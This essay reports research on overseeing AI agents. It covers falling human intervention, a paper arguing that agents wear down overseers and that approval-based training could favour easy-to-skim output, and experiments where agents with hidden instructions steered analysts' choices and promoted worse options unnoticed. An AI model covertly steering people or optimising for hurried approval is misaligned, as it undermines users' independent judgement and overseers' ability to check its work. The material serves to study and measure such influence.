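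Intervening less can be sensible. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In other companies' software that runs on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. This is less reassuring, because mistakes are presumably harder to spot in complex tasks.

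*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) examined the quality of finished work in a small study. Twenty professionals with varying knowledge of data science took a company's hiring test with the same agent, thinking aloud as they worked. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but more often divided the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the link between delegation and invalid solutions may arise because weaker analysts delegated more. Even so, judging participants only by how much they completed would have favoured those more likely to produce invalid solutions.

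### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of current agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them. The paper states a position and draws on other people's research.

A person who uses an AI agent also oversees it, so they have to pursue a goal while judging whether each step towards it is safe. The agent produces plans, commands and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, and it repeatedly requests permission. People get tired of these requests and approve them without looking closely. They also take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do exactly what its plan describes.

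Mitchell and colleagues also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", citing Bainbridge's point that people lose skills they no longer practise.

User approval could also create a feedback loop. Developers may treat approval as a sign that the agent did well and use it to train or evaluate the next version. If tired people approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will favour summaries with those qualities, which make careful review even less likely. This could happen without any developer intending it, wherever approval is used as a measure of correct work.

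The paper lists many remedies for developers of agents and for the organisations that use them. The main ones are in the table.

| Problem | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|
| People adopt the agent's view before forming their own | Overseers record a view first, or choose when to see the agent's |
| The agent asks for too many approvals | It asks only about actions that need human judgement, and groups related changes into one review |
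| Overseers get tired | Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks |
| Skills fade | Regular work without AI |
| Overseers gain by approving | Someone else approves the work, and managers drop targets for volume |
| Nobody notices that reviews are getting worse | Managers plant known errors and track how long reviews take |

Asking people for fewer approvals seems better supported than having them record their own view first, which has had mixed results in experiments. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of its models' actions for other companies were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked permission only for those would need approval for one action in 125. However, a reversible mistake still does harm if nobody notices it, so someone would have to review the other actions in batches.

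Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Another is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that someone still needs the attention and knowledge to use them. A third is that better-trained AI will make oversight unnecessary. They consider this unproven and point out that AI trained on human approval inherits the approvers' weaknesses.

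The argument about workload is convincing and would justify most of these remedies by itself. The claim about lost skill is less certain for agents, since much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation and none of it comes from studies of agents' overseers over several years. The slogan also overstates the evidence, which suggests that people lose skill by handing over work but may keep some of it by checking carefully. The paper describes the feedback loop only as a potential one and gives no example of an agent that became harder to oversee in this way.

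### An agent that argued for randomly chosen options

The paper's remedies mostly aim to help people catch errors, so they would help less where the agent makes no errors but chooses between defensible options. According to *Anthropic's Report on Claude Code Highlights Human-AI Collaboration in Coding* (Miller, 2026), people made about 70% of the planning decisions in some 400,000 sessions, while the agent handled about 80% of the execution. Anthropic describes this as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how, but in data analysis, decisions about how to do the work can determine the answer.

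In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested who really makes such decisions. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused an outcome. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had raised productivity and recommend either extending it to all farms or ending it. The board wanted a gain of about 3–4%.

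The analysis involved four choices, which the data scientist Stephen Turner sets out in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026).

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| Comparison between farms | Levels of productivity, adjusted for other differences | Changes in productivity over time |
| Farms the estimate covers | All members | Only farms in the programme |
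| Weight of each farm | By its production | Equal |

For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, never falsify data, and switch if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts did not know about the coin flips or the instructions.

The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the four analytical decisions, against the 50% expected by chance. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Unless some analysts deliberately did the opposite of what the agent advised, the coin determined 72% of these decisions, and the analysts would have made the other 28% the same way whatever the agent favoured.

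When the agent disagreed with analysts who had already taken a side, they switched in 60% of cases, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on KIberblick, a German site about AI. They were 53 percentage points more likely to switch than analysts whose side the agent supported. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. However, a study of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

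The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). They were also 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate when the agent pushed them towards it (p = 0.11). Both results are compatible with no effect or with a large one.

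By that stage, the earlier choices had already strongly influenced the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A manager who made sure that analysts wrote their own recommendations would therefore have protected the decision that the agent influenced least.

The analysts' own accounts showed little sign of the agent's influence. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Analysts who had followed every coin flip were as confident in their recommendation as the other analysts.

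The size of the effect is uncertain for several reasons. The agent had instructions to take a side, the experiment used a single task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third of them had at most two years' experience in analysis. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their plan publicly only after 17 of the 50 analysts had started. An ordinary agent might argue less one-sidedly, but it wouldn't be neutral, because an agent with no assigned preferences chose the same five options in 91% of test runs.

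The agent also seems to have improved the work in other respects. IT之家 reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of analyses done without the AI and 6% of those done with it. The typical analyst took 90 minutes without it and 65 with it. The coin flips decided which options the agent favoured, not who worked with it, so the two groups may have differed in skill or motivation, but the gap in serious flaws is so wide that such differences are unlikely to explain all of it. A cooperative might reasonably prefer a sound analysis that reflects the agent's choices to a flawed one that reflects the analyst's.

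The danger may be greater when many such analyses are taken together. Suppose 100 teams study the same question with agents that all favour the same options, and each team follows each preference with a probability of 86%, independently of the others. About 55 teams would make the same four choices, compared with six if they chose at random. Readers would take the agreement for independent confirmation. The comparison exaggerates the change because human analysts also share habits, though they learned them from different teachers rather than from one model.

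Agents might remove one source of bias, the analyst's own political opinions. For *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers gave two coding agents an anti-immigration opinion, then had them analyse data on a question that many human teams had studied. The human teams' estimates had shifted towards their own opinions, but the agents' estimates hardly moved. An agent whose results don't depend on its user's politics is useful, but it would also carry whatever preferences it already has into different users' analyses.

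### Deference or reasonable persuasion?

Following the agent in this experiment may have been reasonable, since both options were defensible, the agent's arguments were honest, and the analysts knew little about farming. People often change their minds when a colleague makes a good case. Using the agent's preference to break a tie would be as reasonable as the recruiters using AI recommendations to choose between equally good candidates.

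Analysts who didn't mention the agent may still have been aware of its influence. People who have to justify a statistical method give reasons for it and rarely say who first suggested it. Still, professionals can be influenced without admitting it. The Transmitter describes a study in which researchers manipulated the listed prices of houses. Estate agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as students' did, but the students admitted this and the estate agents largely denied it. Analysts in the Anthropic experiment were never asked a question that would distinguish those who didn't notice the agent's influence from those who didn't think it worth mentioning.

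However, persuasion by good reasons does not easily explain why the arguments for each option worked about as well as the arguments for its rival would have. An analyst who had compared the cases for both options would usually reach the same conclusion whichever one the agent argued for, but most of these analysts heard the case for only one. The agent spoke first in 77% of the decisions and seldom explained why a competent person might choose differently. In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

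An analyst who thought a choice unimportant might not bother to ask about it. But these choices largely determined the recommendation, so analysts who treated them as details misjudged them. It is probably fairest to say that the agent persuaded people who had not yet thought about the question. This is less troubling than blind obedience, but it still means that an analyst's signature is poor evidence of independent judgement.

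A further experiment could separate the explanations. In one group, the agent would state a preference without giving reasons. If analysts followed it just as often, they would be deferring to it. In another, the agent would present the best case for both options before stating its preference. If its influence fell sharply, analysts would have been responding to one-sided argument. A third group would get the same advice from a human colleague, to show how much of the effect is specific to AI.

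Herdağdelen and colleagues also propose presenting both cases, along with asking for the analyst's view first. Turner suggests giving the agent standing instructions to point out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently, and would also want to know how the conclusion changes under the alternatives. An agent can easily test this: four choices with two options each make 16 possible analyses, and the agent could run them all and report how many reach the cooperative's 3% threshold. The choices hardly matter if 15 do, but if only eight do, the recommendation depends on judgement and the analyst can tell the board so.

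Ordinary checks would not reveal this. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which reports interviews with 17 scientists, recommends that anyone delegating data analysis find out which methods and files the agent used and whether someone can reproduce the results. These precautions are sensible, but repeating an analysis with the same choices will produce the same answer, however debatable the choices were.

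### Measuring deference without a right answer

The Anthropic experiment offers a way to measure an agent's influence when nobody can say which decision was correct. Researchers randomly choose which of two options, A or B, the agent will favour, and then compare people's choices:

flip rate = share choosing A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when the agent favours B

The flip rate is zero if people ignore the agent and one if they always follow it. It is a better measure than simple agreement, because people who ignore the agent still agree with it 50% of the time. An agreement rate of 60% corresponds to a flip rate of only 0.2, and 86% corresponds to 0.72.

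The measure works for groups but not for individuals, because each person makes each decision only once. Even someone who decided independently would match all four of the agent's preferences one time in 16. But an organisation could use the measure to test a remedy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the flip rate from 0.72 to 0.5, it would need about 200 independent decisions with the usual agent and another 200 with the new version. It should use old or invented cases, because secretly steering decisions about real people or real money would be hard to justify even when both options are defensible.

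A low flip rate isn't good in itself, because an analyst who ignored all advice would score zero. An organisation wants analysts who respond more to good arguments than to bad ones. To test for this, it could have the agent support its preference with a strong argument in half of the cases and a weak one in the other half. Independent experts would have to agree on which arguments were weak, but not on which option was right. If analysts followed both kinds of argument equally often, they would not be weighing the arguments.

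Another method is to record people's preferences before and after they consult the AI. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues did this with 233 people facing financial and emotional decisions, as Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes. Some of the AI advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option, and preferences for it rose by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions. Yet 79–87% of the people with those advisers called them helpful. The researchers had designed one option to be best, but the shift can be measured even when no option is known to be best. The method suits people who already have a view, but many of the analysts in the Anthropic experiment probably had none when the agent gave its output. Asking them for one in advance would have changed how they worked.

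Mitchell and colleagues suggest three signs that an employer could monitor day to day without an experiment: whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, whether people disagree with the agent less as its work gets more complex, and whether they ask for more evidence when the stakes are higher. Each has an innocent explanation, since reviewers get faster with practice and agents improve. Staff who know they are being timed may also leave a file open while they do something else. An employer can use these figures to decide where to look, then run a randomised test on old cases to establish whether the agent is making the decisions.
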